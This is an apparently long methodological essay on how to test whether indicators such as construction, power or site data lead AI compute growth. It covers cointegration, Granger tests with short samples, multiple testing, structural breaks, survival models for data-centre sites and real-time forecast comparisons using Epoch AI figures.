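The gap is the logarithm of compute minus the value that power and the efficiency trend imply. It is negative when there is less compute than usual for that much power. In that case, compute grows faster than usual if α (alpha) is negative, and power grows more slowly if δ (delta) is positive. Either response helps close the gap.

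In this made-up example, "power" means IT power that is connected and cooled, whether or not chips are using it. Developers have 1,000 megawatts and run 1 million H100-equivalents, the normal amount for that much power. They then open an empty building that raises power to 1,250 megawatts, so the normal amount of compute rises to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. We assume that α is −0.4, δ is zero and there is no other growth.

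| Quarters after opening | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Shortfall from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,093,000 | 13% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,154,000 | 8% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1,191,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 1,214,000 | 3% |

In the first quarter, the gap is ln(1,000,000 ÷ 1,250,000) = −0.223. Multiplying by −0.4 gives log growth of 0.089, or about 9 percent. Only compute adjusts to close the gap, so power is a leading indicator. A forecaster who saw the building open could predict 21 percent more compute a year later, on top of the usual growth.

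If δ were positive and α zero, companies would fit more compute into their existing sites first and add power afterwards, so compute would help to predict power. Engle and Granger showed that at least one of two cointegrated series must respond to the gap, so at least one helps to predict the other. They also showed that a model using only growth rates is wrong for cointegrated series, because it leaves out the gap. In the example, a regression on last quarter's growth in power would miss most of the catching up after the first quarter.

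Metered electricity use would probably not give this kind of lead, because it rises only once the chips are running.

Using American data on consumption and income from 1947 to 1981, Engle and Granger estimated that consumption closed about 14 percent of the gap each quarter, while the response of income was too small to distinguish from zero. But they noted that John Campbell, using a broader measure of consumption and a narrower one of income, found that the gap did help to predict income. An analyst of AI compute should therefore try more than one measure of power before deciding which series leads.

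The equations don't show why a series adjusts. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, showed that the same pattern can appear because one series forecasts the other, without any gradual adjustment. For example, a company might connect power to an empty building because it knows chips it has already ordered will arrive in six months. The power connection would then predict growth in compute without causing it.

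### The "four-decade" study of American energy use

Nademi, Ebtia and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Really Drive the Grid?*, tested whether AI activity and American energy use are cointegrated. They report finding no cointegration with either the Engle–Granger or the Johansen test, and conclude that AI's effect on national energy use is "statistically undetectable". They call the study a four-decade test, but the data are 21 annual observations, from 2004 to 2024.

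Their measures of AI activity are the share prices of AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Alphabet, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. None of them measures compute. Share prices depend on expected profits, and for most of the period those companies earned most of their money from products other than AI. The ChatGPT variable equals 1 in only two or three of the 21 years.

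For energy, they used national consumption of fossil fuels, nuclear power, renewables and total primary energy, which includes fuel for cars and heating. They did not test total electricity use, the series that AI affects most directly.

Their Engle–Granger table also contradicts their summary, because it lists four pairs of share prices and energy series as cointegrated at about the 5 percent level.

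| Share price | Energy series | t-statistic | Beyond −3.66? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Renewables | −61.05 | Yes |
| Intel | Fossil fuels | −6.60 | Yes |
| Alphabet | Renewables | −6.05 | Yes |
| AMD | Total primary energy | −3.29 | No |

The last column uses MacKinnon's threshold for 21 observations and a constant. Three of the four pairs pass it, although the paper's main claim is that no long-run relationship exists.

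These results are not good evidence that AI and energy are connected, either. The same table gives a t-statistic of −14.1 for Nvidia's share price and the American population, which nobody would expect to share a long-run path. A value of −61 from 21 observations implies an almost perfect fit, which can happen when a test includes too many lagged changes for the amount of data. The tests seem unreliable as evidence for or against a connection. The paper gives no results for Johansen's test.

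Nademi and colleagues also tried to forecast energy use. They say a linear model explained about 90 percent of the variation in fossil fuel and total energy use in years not used to fit it, and that adding AI measures did not help. But their tables give that model an R-squared of −1.99 for fossil fuels and −1.86 for total energy, which means it did worse than always predicting the average. The tables do not compare forecasts with and without the AI measures.

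Even a well-run version of these tests would probably have found nothing, because AI was such a small part of national demand. If AI accounted for a quarter of the electricity that American data centres used in 2024, it used about 1.2 percent of the country's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy. Its share was close to zero for most of the period. Koomey finds in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* that American electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1 percent in 2024. These tests therefore cover only one year of the recent growth in electricity demand.

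AI had probably not visibly changed national energy use by 2024, but its small share of demand supports this conclusion more strongly than the tests do. Energy Daily reported a similar finding by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Georgia Tech, who estimated that AI in the United States uses about as much energy as Iceland.

AI compute and its own electricity use may still be connected, because the power used by AI chips could follow compute perfectly and go undetected in a total that also includes cars, factories and heating. The result also doesn't justify Nademi and colleagues' suggestion that national forecasts can leave AI out for now. According to the United States Energy Association's *AI, Energy Security, and the Strategic Value of Reliable Power*, the EIA forecast in April 2026 that American electricity demand would grow by 3.3 percent in 2027, and large computing centres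 were already a major driver of growth.

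## Short samples, shared causes and changing relationships

Epoch AI's 16 quarters of chip sales, from 2022 to 2025, give only 15 growth rates. A Granger test with four lags leaves 11 usable quarters for estimating nine coefficients: a constant, four for past compute growth and four for past values of the indicator. That leaves two degrees of freedom, so the F-statistic has to exceed about 19.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

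The complete data cover even fewer quarters, because Epoch AI had only partial figures for the first five quarters and the last one. The other ten quarters give nine growth rates. Using four lags would leave five usable quarters, too few to estimate nine coefficients at all.

### What so small a test can detect

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when an effect is real. Suppose construction growth leads compute growth, and that in a very long sample, adding past construction growth to a forecast based on past compute growth would reduce the squared error by 20 percent. The table shows how often a Granger test on 15 growth rates would detect this lead, assuming otherwise ideal data.

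| Lags | Usable quarters | Coefficients | 5% threshold for F | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 4.8 | 40% |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 19.2 | 8% |

With four lags, the test would detect the lead 8 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent of the time it would report a lead if none existed. A finding of "no significant lead" is therefore very weak evidence against one. A forecaster who began with even odds on a lead should lower the probability only to 49 percent after a negative result. With one lag, a negative result would lower it to 39 percent.

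Researchers often aim for 80 percent statistical power. For a lead of this size, that would take about nine years of quarterly data with one lag and about 15 years with four lags.

Simulations show that short samples also produce false leads. In *Monte Carlo Evidence on Cointegration and Causation*, Zapata and Rambaldi (1996) generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each model and sample size. In their simplest model, Toda and Yamamoto's version of the test detected a real influence in 51 percent of samples with 25 observations, 80 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 100. With 25 observations, its false-positive rate was 10 percent in the simplest model and 55 percent in a more complex one with an unnecessary extra lag, compared with an intended rate of 5 percent.

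Another test did much better in the simplest model, detecting the influence in 93 percent of samples of 25 with a false-positive rate of 6.5 percent. But the test used the long-run link that Zapata and Rambaldi had built into their data, and an analyst of AI compute would first have to show that such a link exists.

### The cost of searching

An analyst who tries 20 indicators at four lags each runs 80 tests. If none of the indicators leads compute, about four tests will be significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 98 percent.

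The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 80 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 80 = 0.000625, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5 percent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that meets this condition, and accepts it and all the smaller ones:

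p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ 80

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0015, 0.0021 and 0.03. Only the first is significant under the Bonferroni correction, but the first four are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the fourth is below its threshold of 0.0025 and the fifth is above its threshold of 0.0031.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real leads harder to find. The Bonferroni threshold would cut the power of the one-lag test from 40 percent to about 2 percent. A forecaster who names one indicator and one lag before seeing the results needs no correction and keeps the 40 percent power. The forecaster should also choose the dates, the data vintage and the form of the series in advance, because trying several versions of any of these means running more tests.

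Undisclosed searching can produce significant results in published research. Bruns and Stern (2015), in *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*, collected 126 tests of whether energy use leads economic output, and 126 of the reverse, from 23 studies. In each direction, nearly half of the tests that also included capital and labour were significant, although these tests had a median of only 14 degrees of freedom.

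Evidence for a real relationship should get stronger as samples grow. Bruns and Stern found no such pattern once they allowed for the number of lags, and concluded that the tests did not show a genuine relationship. They mainly blamed the use of too many lags. In short samples, the Akaike criterion, a common formula for choosing lags, tends to pick too many, which makes false positives more common. Researchers also have an incentive to publish significant results. But Bruns and Stern accept that the studies could have missed a real link by leaving out other influences, such as energy prices.

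### One plan behind several series

Leaving out an influence can also create a false lead. Suppose a company raises its investment plan, then buys land after one quarter, signs power contracts after two, orders chips after four and has the new compute running after six. Land purchases then come three quarters before chip orders and five before compute. With enough data, a test on any pair would find a lead, even if buying land has no effect of its own on chip orders.

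The sequence can also change. During a chip shortage, a company might order chips before it looks for land, and chip orders would then seem to lead land purchases.

To test whether land purchases improve a forecast that already uses the plan, an analyst includes past values of the plan in both Granger regressions.

Carlos-Sandberg and Clack (2019) simulated a shared cause in *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors*. One series affected a second after one step and a third after two, so the second could seem to cause the third. Adding the first series to the regression can expose the false link, but doing so reliably takes a lot of data. Even at a lenient 30 percent significance level, the test needed 300 observations, or 75 years of quarterly data, to stop missing real links.

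There are too few AI data to run this test with four lags. With three series, it would have to estimate 13 coefficients from only 11 usable quarters. Using one lag reduces that to four coefficients, but the test would then miss the effect of a plan that takes six quarters to change compute.

Outsiders also can't observe the plan directly. The closest public measure is probably capital spending guidance, which can change for accounting reasons. If guidance captures only part of the plan, land purchases will still seem to help predict compute, because they contain information about the rest.

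Controlling for too much can hide a useful indicator. If the plan affects compute mainly through chip orders, including those orders in the regression could make the plan look irrelevant, even though it would give earlier warning than the orders.

### Placebo checks

A placebo check repeats the test with a series that should show no lead. Warehouse construction is a reasonable choice because it shares builders, interest rates and Census Bureau methods with data-centre construction but adds no AI chips. If warehouse spending seemed to lead compute just as strongly, the data-centre result would probably reflect the wider economy or a fault in the test.

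Using many placebos gives a more precise answer. Suppose an analyst repeats the test on 99 unrelated construction series and seven do at least as well as data-centre construction. The p-value is then (7 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 8 percent.

Analysts can also make placebos by shuffling the data. *Time-dependent relations between gaps and returns in a Bitcoin order book* (2021) compared Granger tests on real and randomly shuffled market data. The results looked very similar for most pairs of series, which suggests that the standard test had found little beyond chance. But shuffling is as misleading for persistent series as it is for random walks, so artificial series with the same persistence as the real ones make better placebos.

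A clean placebo result is reassuring only if the test had enough power. A four-lag test on AI compute would rarely detect a lead in any series, so not detecting one in warehouse construction would provide almost no reassurance.

### When the relationship changes

A regression also assumes that the relationship stays the same throughout the sample. This is doubtful for AI compute. Since 2022, demand has surged, new chips have raised compute per megawatt, some sites have begun generating their own power, and Texas has changed its filing rules. A single regression averages the old and new relationships and may describe neither. A break, meaning a lasting change in level or growth rate, can also make a series with a fixed trend look as if it has a unit root.

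To see why, take a series with no random shocks. Its natural logarithm rises by 0.448 a quarter until quarter 5 (sixfold growth a year) and by 0.229 a quarter after that (2.5-fold). A straight line fitted to 16 quarters is too high for the first three, too low for the next eight and too high for the last five. The residuals have a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.27, even lower than the average of 0.32 that Granger and Newbold found for unrelated random walks, so the change in slope alone makes the series seem to wander.

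Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that a longer sample does not solve this problem, because standard tests can't reject a unit root even in very large samples if the series varies around a trend with one break. He devised a test that allows for a break at a known date and, after allowing for a drop in 1929, rejected a unit root in 11 of 14 economic series that earlier researchers had studied.

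Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the break dates as given, although analysts usually pick them after seeing the data. Their test tries every possible date, keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root, and uses a stricter threshold to allow for the search. They found weaker evidence against a unit root than Perron had in many of the series, but stronger evidence in several, including industrial production.

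For a break in both level and slope, the 5 percent threshold for the Zivot–Andrews test is about −5.1, compared with −3.41 for an ordinary Dickey–Fuller test with a trend. Lucchetti (2026) recalculated the thresholds with far more simulations in *An improved density approximation for the Zivot–Andrews test* and found only small differences. But he advises against using his results on samples much smaller than 64 observations (16 years of quarterly data).

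A break can also hide a long-run link between two series. Gregory and Hansen (1992), in *Residual-based Tests For Cointegration In Models With Regime Shifts*, found that the usual cointegration test is much worse at detecting a link that has changed. A new chip generation could cause such a change in the link between AI compute and power.

*Tests for Cointegration in Models with Regime and Trend Shifts* (Gregory and Hansen, 1996) offers a remedy similar to Zivot and Andrews's. It lets the constant, the trend and the link between the series all change once, at an unknown date. For two series, the threshold is −5.50 instead of −3.78. A significant result is evidence of a long-run link, but not of a break, because the test can also detect a link that never changed.

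This test cannot work on 16 quarters. With a break after quarter 3, three coefficients are fitted to three observations, so the fit is perfect whatever the data. For AI compute, it would be better to choose a break date before running the test, based on something outside the series, such as a chip launch or the start of a filing rule. But a date near either end of the sample would leave too few quarters on one side to estimate the change.

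### Using many units instead of one total

Collecting more quarterly data takes time, and the relationships may change again in the meantime. Analysts can get more information from the same years by following many companies, regions or sites.

EViews (2017) describes a version of the Granger test for such data, which Dumitrescu and Hurlin published in 2012. The analyst tests each unit separately and averages the test statistics. With one lag and long series, the average should be about 1 if there is no lead anywhere. A statistic of 1.8 would be unremarkable for a single region, but an average of 1.8 across 20 independent regions would be about 2.5 standard errors above 1, which is significant. It would show a lead in at least one region, but not necessarily in all.

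A time-to-event model suits individual sites better, because a site usually gets its first power only once. Epoch AI publishes dated records of each site's construction status and power capacity, which could supply the data.

In a made-up sample of ten sites, six first received power 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 24 months after land clearing. The other four still have no power 8, 13, 18 and 26 months after clearing.

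The median for the six finished sites is 15 months. That is too optimistic, because slow sites are more likely to be unfinished. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each unfinished site for as long as analysts have observed it:

share without power = previous share × (1 − sites starting ÷ sites still waiting)

| Months since clearing | Sites still waiting | Sites starting | Share without power afterwards |
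|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 78% |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 65% |
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 52% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 35% |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 17% |

The first row leaves out the site cleared eight months ago, because nobody knows yet whether it will have power by month 10. The share without power first falls below half at 20 months, so the estimated median is 20 months instead of 15.

We can also use this table to forecast when the unfinished sites will start. After 18 months, 52 percent of sites are still without power, and after 24 months, 17 percent are. A site that has waited 18 months therefore has a chance of 1 − 17 ÷ 52, or about 67 percent, of starting within the next six months. The next table gives each site a made-up capacity and assumes that the whole site starts at once.

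| Months since clearing | Capacity (MW) | Chance of starting within six months | Expected capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 35% | 106 |
| 13 | 500 | 33% | 167 |
| 18 | 800 | 67% | 533 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 806 |

The site cleared 26 months ago is missing because the other sites provide no evidence about what happens after that age. Real campuses open in stages, so modelling each building separately would be better.

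An extended version, the Cox model, can test indicators:

chance of starting this month = usual chance at that age × a multiplier for each indicator

A multiplier of 2 for a signed power contract means that sites with a contract are twice as likely to start in any given month as other sites of the same age. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling, an analyst would need about 65 sites that have started, if half of all sites have a contract. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites, but many are not yet running.

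### Limits of the site data

Delays at different sites are correlated because many sites share an owner or supplier. Suppose 20 companies own five sites each, and the correlation between the delays at any two sites of the same company is 0.3. The 100 sites then provide about as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45 independent ones. A turbine shortage could also delay sites with different owners, which would reduce that number further.

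The method also assumes that an unfinished site has the same prospects as others of its age. That may be wrong for a paused project, such as the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where construction stopped in January 2025. Cancelled projects need a separate category, because treating them as unfinished assumes they could still start.

Some dates are also too uncertain to use as exact values. If one image shows an idle building and the next, taken three months later, shows it running, analysts should record the start as falling somewhere between the two dates. They should leave out start dates that Epoch AI assumed from the date of the roof.

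How sites enter the database can bias the results in either direction. Suppose analysts did not find the site that started in month 16 until month 15. They could not have seen it start before month 15, so it should not count as waiting until then. Removing it from the first three rows of the Kaplan–Meier table lowers the estimated median from 20 months to 16.

Data that omits failed projects makes projects look more successful than they are. Epoch AI leaves out most speculative projects, so a model fitted to its data can't estimate how likely a land purchase or grid request is to lead to a data centre, though it can estimate how long a promising project takes once work is under way.

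## Judging an indicator by the forecasts it makes

The decisive test of an indicator is whether it improves the accuracy of forecasts made before the outcome is known. Granger and cointegration tests usually fit a relationship to outcomes the analyst already has. Forecasting in advance is a harder test because the relationship has to continue to hold and the analyst can't adjust the model to suit the result.

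Economists have tested leading indicators for decades, and many that fitted past data well went on to forecast badly. Indicators should therefore be judged by their forecasts, even though the main argument against forecast tests is that they use data inefficiently. An analyst who keeps half of a sample for checking has only half left for estimation and can easily miss a real lead, which is a serious problem with 16 quarters of data.

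### Koopmans and indicators without theory

In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published a large statistical study of business cycles, which measured when each series turned up or down without first explaining why. Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, objected that a regularity nobody has traced to people's behaviour, institutions or technology is "an instrument of unknown reliability". Such a regularity may last as long as the conditions behind it, but a forecaster who doesn't know those conditions can't tell when they have changed.

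Burns and Mitchell found that pig iron production and orders for railway freight cars recovered before the rest of the economy in early cycles, but that this lead disappeared in later ones. Koopmans suspected that slower long-run growth was at least part of the reason. When a series is growing fast, its trend soon outweighs a temporary fall, so the series starts rising again early. If the trend slows, the same temporary fall takes longer to outweigh, and the upturn comes later. AI compute could show a similar effect, because growth in quarterly additions has slowed sharply since 2023.

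Indicators can still be useful without much theory. Auerbach, in *The Index of Leading Indicators*, tested the American index of twelve leading series decades later and found that it helped to explain business cycles. The official weights hardly mattered, because an index with equal weights was indistinguishable from the official one.

For AI compute, physical reasoning can supply some of the theory Koopmans wanted. For example, we can expect construction to stop leading compute when chips are scarcer than buildings. This reasoning doesn't prove that construction improves forecasts, but forecasters can use it to decide what to watch for.

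### The American leading index in real time

Forecasters have only the figures available on the day, and statistical agencies often revise them later. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, used monthly vintages of American data from 1989 to 2009, each vintage being the dataset as it stood on a given date, and found some large revisions. For example, the annualised growth of industrial production in the second half of 2007 went from 0.8 percent in the first release to 2.2 percent in the last. Data-centre construction spending presents a similar problem, since the figure for January 2026 was later revised up by 18 percent.

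Diebold and Rudebusch showed in 1991 that revised data can make an indicator look more useful than it was at the time. They used the composite leading index, which combines several series into one, to forecast monthly industrial production in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Heij and colleagues, the index improved the forecasts substantially when they were made with revised data. With the data available at the time, the improvement disappeared, and a model using only past industrial production was often the most accurate.

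Diebold and Rudebusch thought the likely cause was that the index's compilers had changed its components over the years, choosing ones that fitted past cycles. The later version would then seem to have predicted recessions that the original had missed.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, disagreed. They worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and found that even the versions published at the time improved real-time forecasts. The list of components had gone through six major revisions since 1938, mostly, they said, because better data became available or old data were discontinued. But they acknowledged that the 1996 revision had removed two false recession signals from the historical record, and they couldn't rule out some selection of this kind.

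They had also changed the target from industrial production alone to the Conference Board's broader coincident index. Heij and colleagues tested both targets on two decades of vintages and got the opposite of the earlier results. The leading index reduced the squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10 to 15 percent but did not improve forecasts of the broader index. They suggested that a later Conference Board study had found an improvement partly because it used figures that forecasters would not yet have had.

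*Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) warns against the common shortcut of using real-time figures for the indicator but final figures for past values of the target, because this obscures how well the indicator predicts.

An indicator's usefulness also depends on how far ahead it is used to forecast. Dovern and Ziegler (2008), in *Predicting Growth Rates and Recessions*, found that almost all the American indicators they tested in real time improved short-run growth forecasts, but results four quarters ahead were mixed. A claim that an indicator "works" therefore means little unless it states what is being forecast, how far ahead, and with which vintage of the data.

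### How often a good indicator stays good

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested up to 43 indicators in each of seven rich countries. They made each forecast using only data from earlier quarters, though in its revised form, and compared it with a benchmark based on the target's own past:

relative error = mean squared error with the indicator ÷ mean squared error of the benchmark

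A relative error below 1 means the indicator improved the forecasts. The term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, is one of the best-known indicators. Its relative error in forecasting American GDP growth four quarters ahead was 0.48 in 1971–84, so it cut the squared error by about half. In 1985–99 it was 2.51, so forecasters would have done much better without the term spread.

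There was a good theory for why the term spread should predict growth. Central banks raise short-term rates to slow the economy, which narrows the spread before growth falls. The relationship was still unstable, although the theory suggested that a change in monetary policy could weaken it.

The table shows how 211 combinations of country, financial indicator and target performed in the two periods, again for forecasts four quarters ahead.

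| Beat the benchmark in | Output forecasts | Inflation forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 10% | 6% |
| 1971–84 only | 21% | 18% |
| 1985–99 only | 16% | 29% |
| Neither period | 53% | 46% |

If success in one period were unrelated to success in the next, about 8 percent of the output forecasts and 9 percent of the inflation forecasts would have succeeded in both. The actual shares were close to these, so success in the first period was almost no help in predicting success in the second.

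Granger tests did not identify the reliable indicators either. Of all the indicators of output growth, 44 percent passed a Granger test at the 5 percent level, but only 12 percent beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. The American term spread passed at the 1 percent level. Stock and Watson also simulated data in which the relationships never changed. The typical difference in relative error between the two periods was about three times larger in the real data than in the simulations, so chance alone does not explain the instability.

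Combining forecasts worked better than choosing one. Stock and Watson averaged the forecasts from all the indicators after dropping the highest and lowest. For consumer price inflation, the average beat the benchmark in 41 of 42 cases and tied in the other. But for American GDP growth four quarters ahead in 1985–99, it was 1 percent worse than the benchmark.

Averaging forecasts helps most when they fail for different reasons. When Stock and Watson added the same extra indicator to every output model, the combined forecasts improved less, because one bad indicator affected them all. Forecasts of AI compute have this weakness if they all rely on the same estimates of chip sales or site capacity.

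### Setting up a fair comparison

A forecaster can apply the same method to AI compute in five steps.

1. Fix the target, the horizon and the source that will settle the result. An example is the H100-equivalents at the largest single site on 1 July 2027, as Epoch AI's database lists it three months later.
2. Save a dated copy of all the data.
3. Make one forecast from the trend alone and another that adds the indicator, estimating both from the saved data.
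4. Repeat this every quarter without changing the earlier forecasts.
5. When the outcomes arrive, compare the two sets of errors.

It is usually best to measure errors in logarithms, so that a forecast of twice the true amount counts as much as a forecast of half.

An analyst who doesn't want to wait can run the steps on past data, but 16 quarters allow very few forecasts. If the analyst needs the first nine quarters to estimate the models and forecasts three quarters ahead, the first forecast is for quarter 12, so only five can be scored. The result will also look too good if the analyst uses today's revised figures instead of those available when each forecast would have been made.

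### Telling an improvement from luck

The indicator might have smaller errors just by chance. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Robert Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, the analyst calculates

gain = (error without the indicator)² − (error with the indicator)²

and then

Diebold–Mariano statistic = average gain ÷ standard error of the average gain

The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate. In a large sample, a statistic above about 1.64 is significant at the 5 percent level if the analyst is testing only for an improvement.

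Errors in successive forecasts are correlated when the forecasts look more than one quarter ahead. Two forecasts for three quarters ahead, made in successive quarters, cover two of the same quarters, so a surprise in either of those quarters affects both errors. The standard error has to allow for this correlation.

The test finds too many improvements when there are few forecasts. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction for n forecasts made h quarters ahead:

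corrected statistic = original × √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ n) ÷ n)

They also recommended the stricter thresholds of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five forecasts made three quarters ahead, the correction cuts the statistic by about half and the threshold rises to 2.13, so the uncorrected statistic would have to exceed about 4.3 to pass.

A further problem arises when one model contains the other, as when an analyst adds construction spending to a trend model. If construction is useless, its true coefficient is zero, but the estimated coefficient will not be exactly zero and will add noise to the forecasts. The larger model is then likely to have larger errors, so the Diebold–Mariano test is biased against the indicator. In 2007 Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed an adjustment that adds back an estimate of this noise:

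adjusted gain = gain + (forecast without − forecast with)²

The analyst divides the average adjusted gain by its standard error, as before. This made-up example has eight forecasts of quarterly growth in newly added compute, each made one quarter ahead.

| Quarter | Actual growth (%) | Forecast without | Forecast with | Gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 21 | 30 |
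| 2 | 30 | 25 | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 26 | 28 | −12 | −8 |
| 4 | 32 | 26 | 29 | 27 | 36 |
| 5 | 26 | 27 | 24 | −3 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 26 | 23 | 39 | 48 |
| 7 | 28 | 25 | 22 | −27 | −18 |
| 8 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | | | | 8.5 | 15.25 |

The indicator reduced the squared error by 38 percent, but the reduction is not statistically significant. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is 1.18, or 1.11 after the correction, well below the threshold of 1.89 for eight forecasts. If the gains kept the same average and spread, the analyst would need about 40 forecasts, or ten years of quarterly data, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

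The Clark–West statistic is 1.92, just above the usual threshold of 1.64, although that threshold is only approximate for so few forecasts. This is compatible with the Diebold–Mariano result because Clark–West tests whether the indicator contains any information that a forecaster with enough data could use, while Diebold–Mariano tests whether these particular forecasts were more accurate. The Diebold–Mariano result matters more to someone who has to use the forecasts now.

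Stock and Watson note that the original Diebold–Mariano test was designed for forecasts without estimated coefficients. It therefore suits comparing published forecasts, such as those of two research firms.

### How hard the trend is to beat

For AI compute, the natural benchmark is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI puts the record for a single site at 80,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024 and 470,000 on 23 December 2025. Extending the line through those two points to 28 May 2026 gives a forecast of about 820,000, which is 8 percent higher than the recorded figure of 760,000.

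Other simple methods give different results for the same date.

| Method | Forecast for 28 May 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change after December 2025 | 470,000 | −38% |
| Line through September 2024 and December 2025 | 780,000 | +3% |
| Line through August 2024 and December 2025 | 820,000 | +8% |
| Line fitted to all six records up to December 2025 | 860,000 | +13% |

All three lines come within 13 percent, which is less than the usual uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates for record sites, so even an excellent indicator could hardly have shown an improvement in these five months.

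The comparison makes the trend look more accurate than it should, for two reasons. First, it uses records from the June 2026 version of the database, and a forecaster in December 2025 would have had far fewer sites and perhaps different values. Second, the record moves in jumps, so the line's error depends on the date chosen, and this date happens to give a small one. On 22 March 2026 the line through August 2024 and December 2025 was 32 percent too high. The next day new capacity opened at New Carlisle, and the line was 6 percent too low. A fair test would use several dates chosen in advance.

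Over a longer period, extrapolating the trend and tracking sites have been about equally accurate. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast of 1.4 million for the largest site of 2026 was 5 percent below its latest estimate. A line through the August 2024 and October 2025 records gives about 1.6 million, which is 8 percent above that estimate. One comparison with such similar errors can't show that tracking sites is more accurate.

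### When the sites and the trend disagree

The two methods are more informative when they give different answers. For example, Epoch AI forecast in June 2026 that after Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, the record would not be broken again until the second half of 2027. If the record instead doubled every seven months from that level, it would reach about 3.6 million by July 2027.

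That figure slightly understates the trend's accuracy, because Colossus 2 was about 25 percent above the line when it took the record. Epoch AI's own fitted line gives 2.9 million H100-equivalents for July 2027. The table compares that line with the sites Epoch AI expected to hold the record, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Date | Fitted trend | 90% interval | Largest site projected in June 2026 |
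|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 0.9 | 0.7–1.1 | 1.1 (Colossus 2) |
| Late November 2026 | 1.4 | 1.1–1.9 | 1.1 (Colossus 2) |
| 1 July 2027 | 2.9 | 2.1–4.0 | 1.1 (Colossus 2) |
| 1 October 2027 | 3.9 | 2.7–5.5 | 2.0 (Google's Goodnight site) |
| 15 November 2027 | 4.5 | 3.1–6.4 | 3.5 (QTS Cedar Rapids) |
| 1 January 2028 | 5.2 | 3.6–7.6 | 3.7 (Meta's Hyperion) |

Epoch AI described the last two projections as a return to trend. Both are back inside the interval, but they are still 22 and 29 percent below the trend line.

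Part of the forecast is already out of date because Colossus 2 has grown. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI still called it the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's late-November estimate was 1.475 million, close to the 1.4 million on the trend line and a third above the June projection. If the record stays at 1.475 million, it will fall below the 90 percent interval in about March 2027.

The outcome on 1 July 2027 will show more.

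| Largest site on 1 July 2027 | Closer forecast | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, still about 1.5 million | Sites | Tracking sites can reveal a pause that the trend misses |
| Colossus 2, expanded to about 2.9 million | Trend | Analysts can find new sites but underestimate expansions |
| Another site, about 2.9 million | Trend | Analysts missed a large site or expected it to open too late |

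The midpoint between the June projection of 1.1 million and the fitted line's 2.9 million is about 1.8 million on a logarithmic scale. A result below that would favour the site-based June projection, and a result above it would favour the trend. Using 3.6 million as the trend forecast would move the midpoint to 2.0 million, so forecasters should agree now on which trend forecast to use. A result near either midpoint would not clearly favour either side, given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates.

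Even a clear result would be a single observation. The dates of individual buildings provide many more, as in SynMax's check of 168 projects, and a forecaster could score predictions against them every quarter while waiting for the record to change.

### A checklist for a new indicator

1. What is the target? Name the measure, the date and the source that will settle the result.
2. Why should the indicator move first? Give the physical or commercial reason, and say what would make the lead disappear.
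3. Did anyone use the indicator to calculate the target, or the target to calculate the indicator? If so, find a separate source for one of them before testing anything.
4. When does each figure become public? Subtract the publication delay from the lead.
5. How much do the figures change later? Test with old vintages if they exist, and start saving copies if they don't.
6. How accurate is a trend line on the same dates? Choose the line before seeing the outcomes.
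7. How many indicators, lags and starting dates did the analyst try? Ask for all the results, including the failures.
8. How many separate outcomes support the claim? Five overlapping forecasts count for much less than five independent ones.
9. Has the indicator helped in more than one period, including one when compute moved away from its trend?
10. Does adding it improve an average of the existing forecasts? If it relies on the same data as they do, it may add very little.
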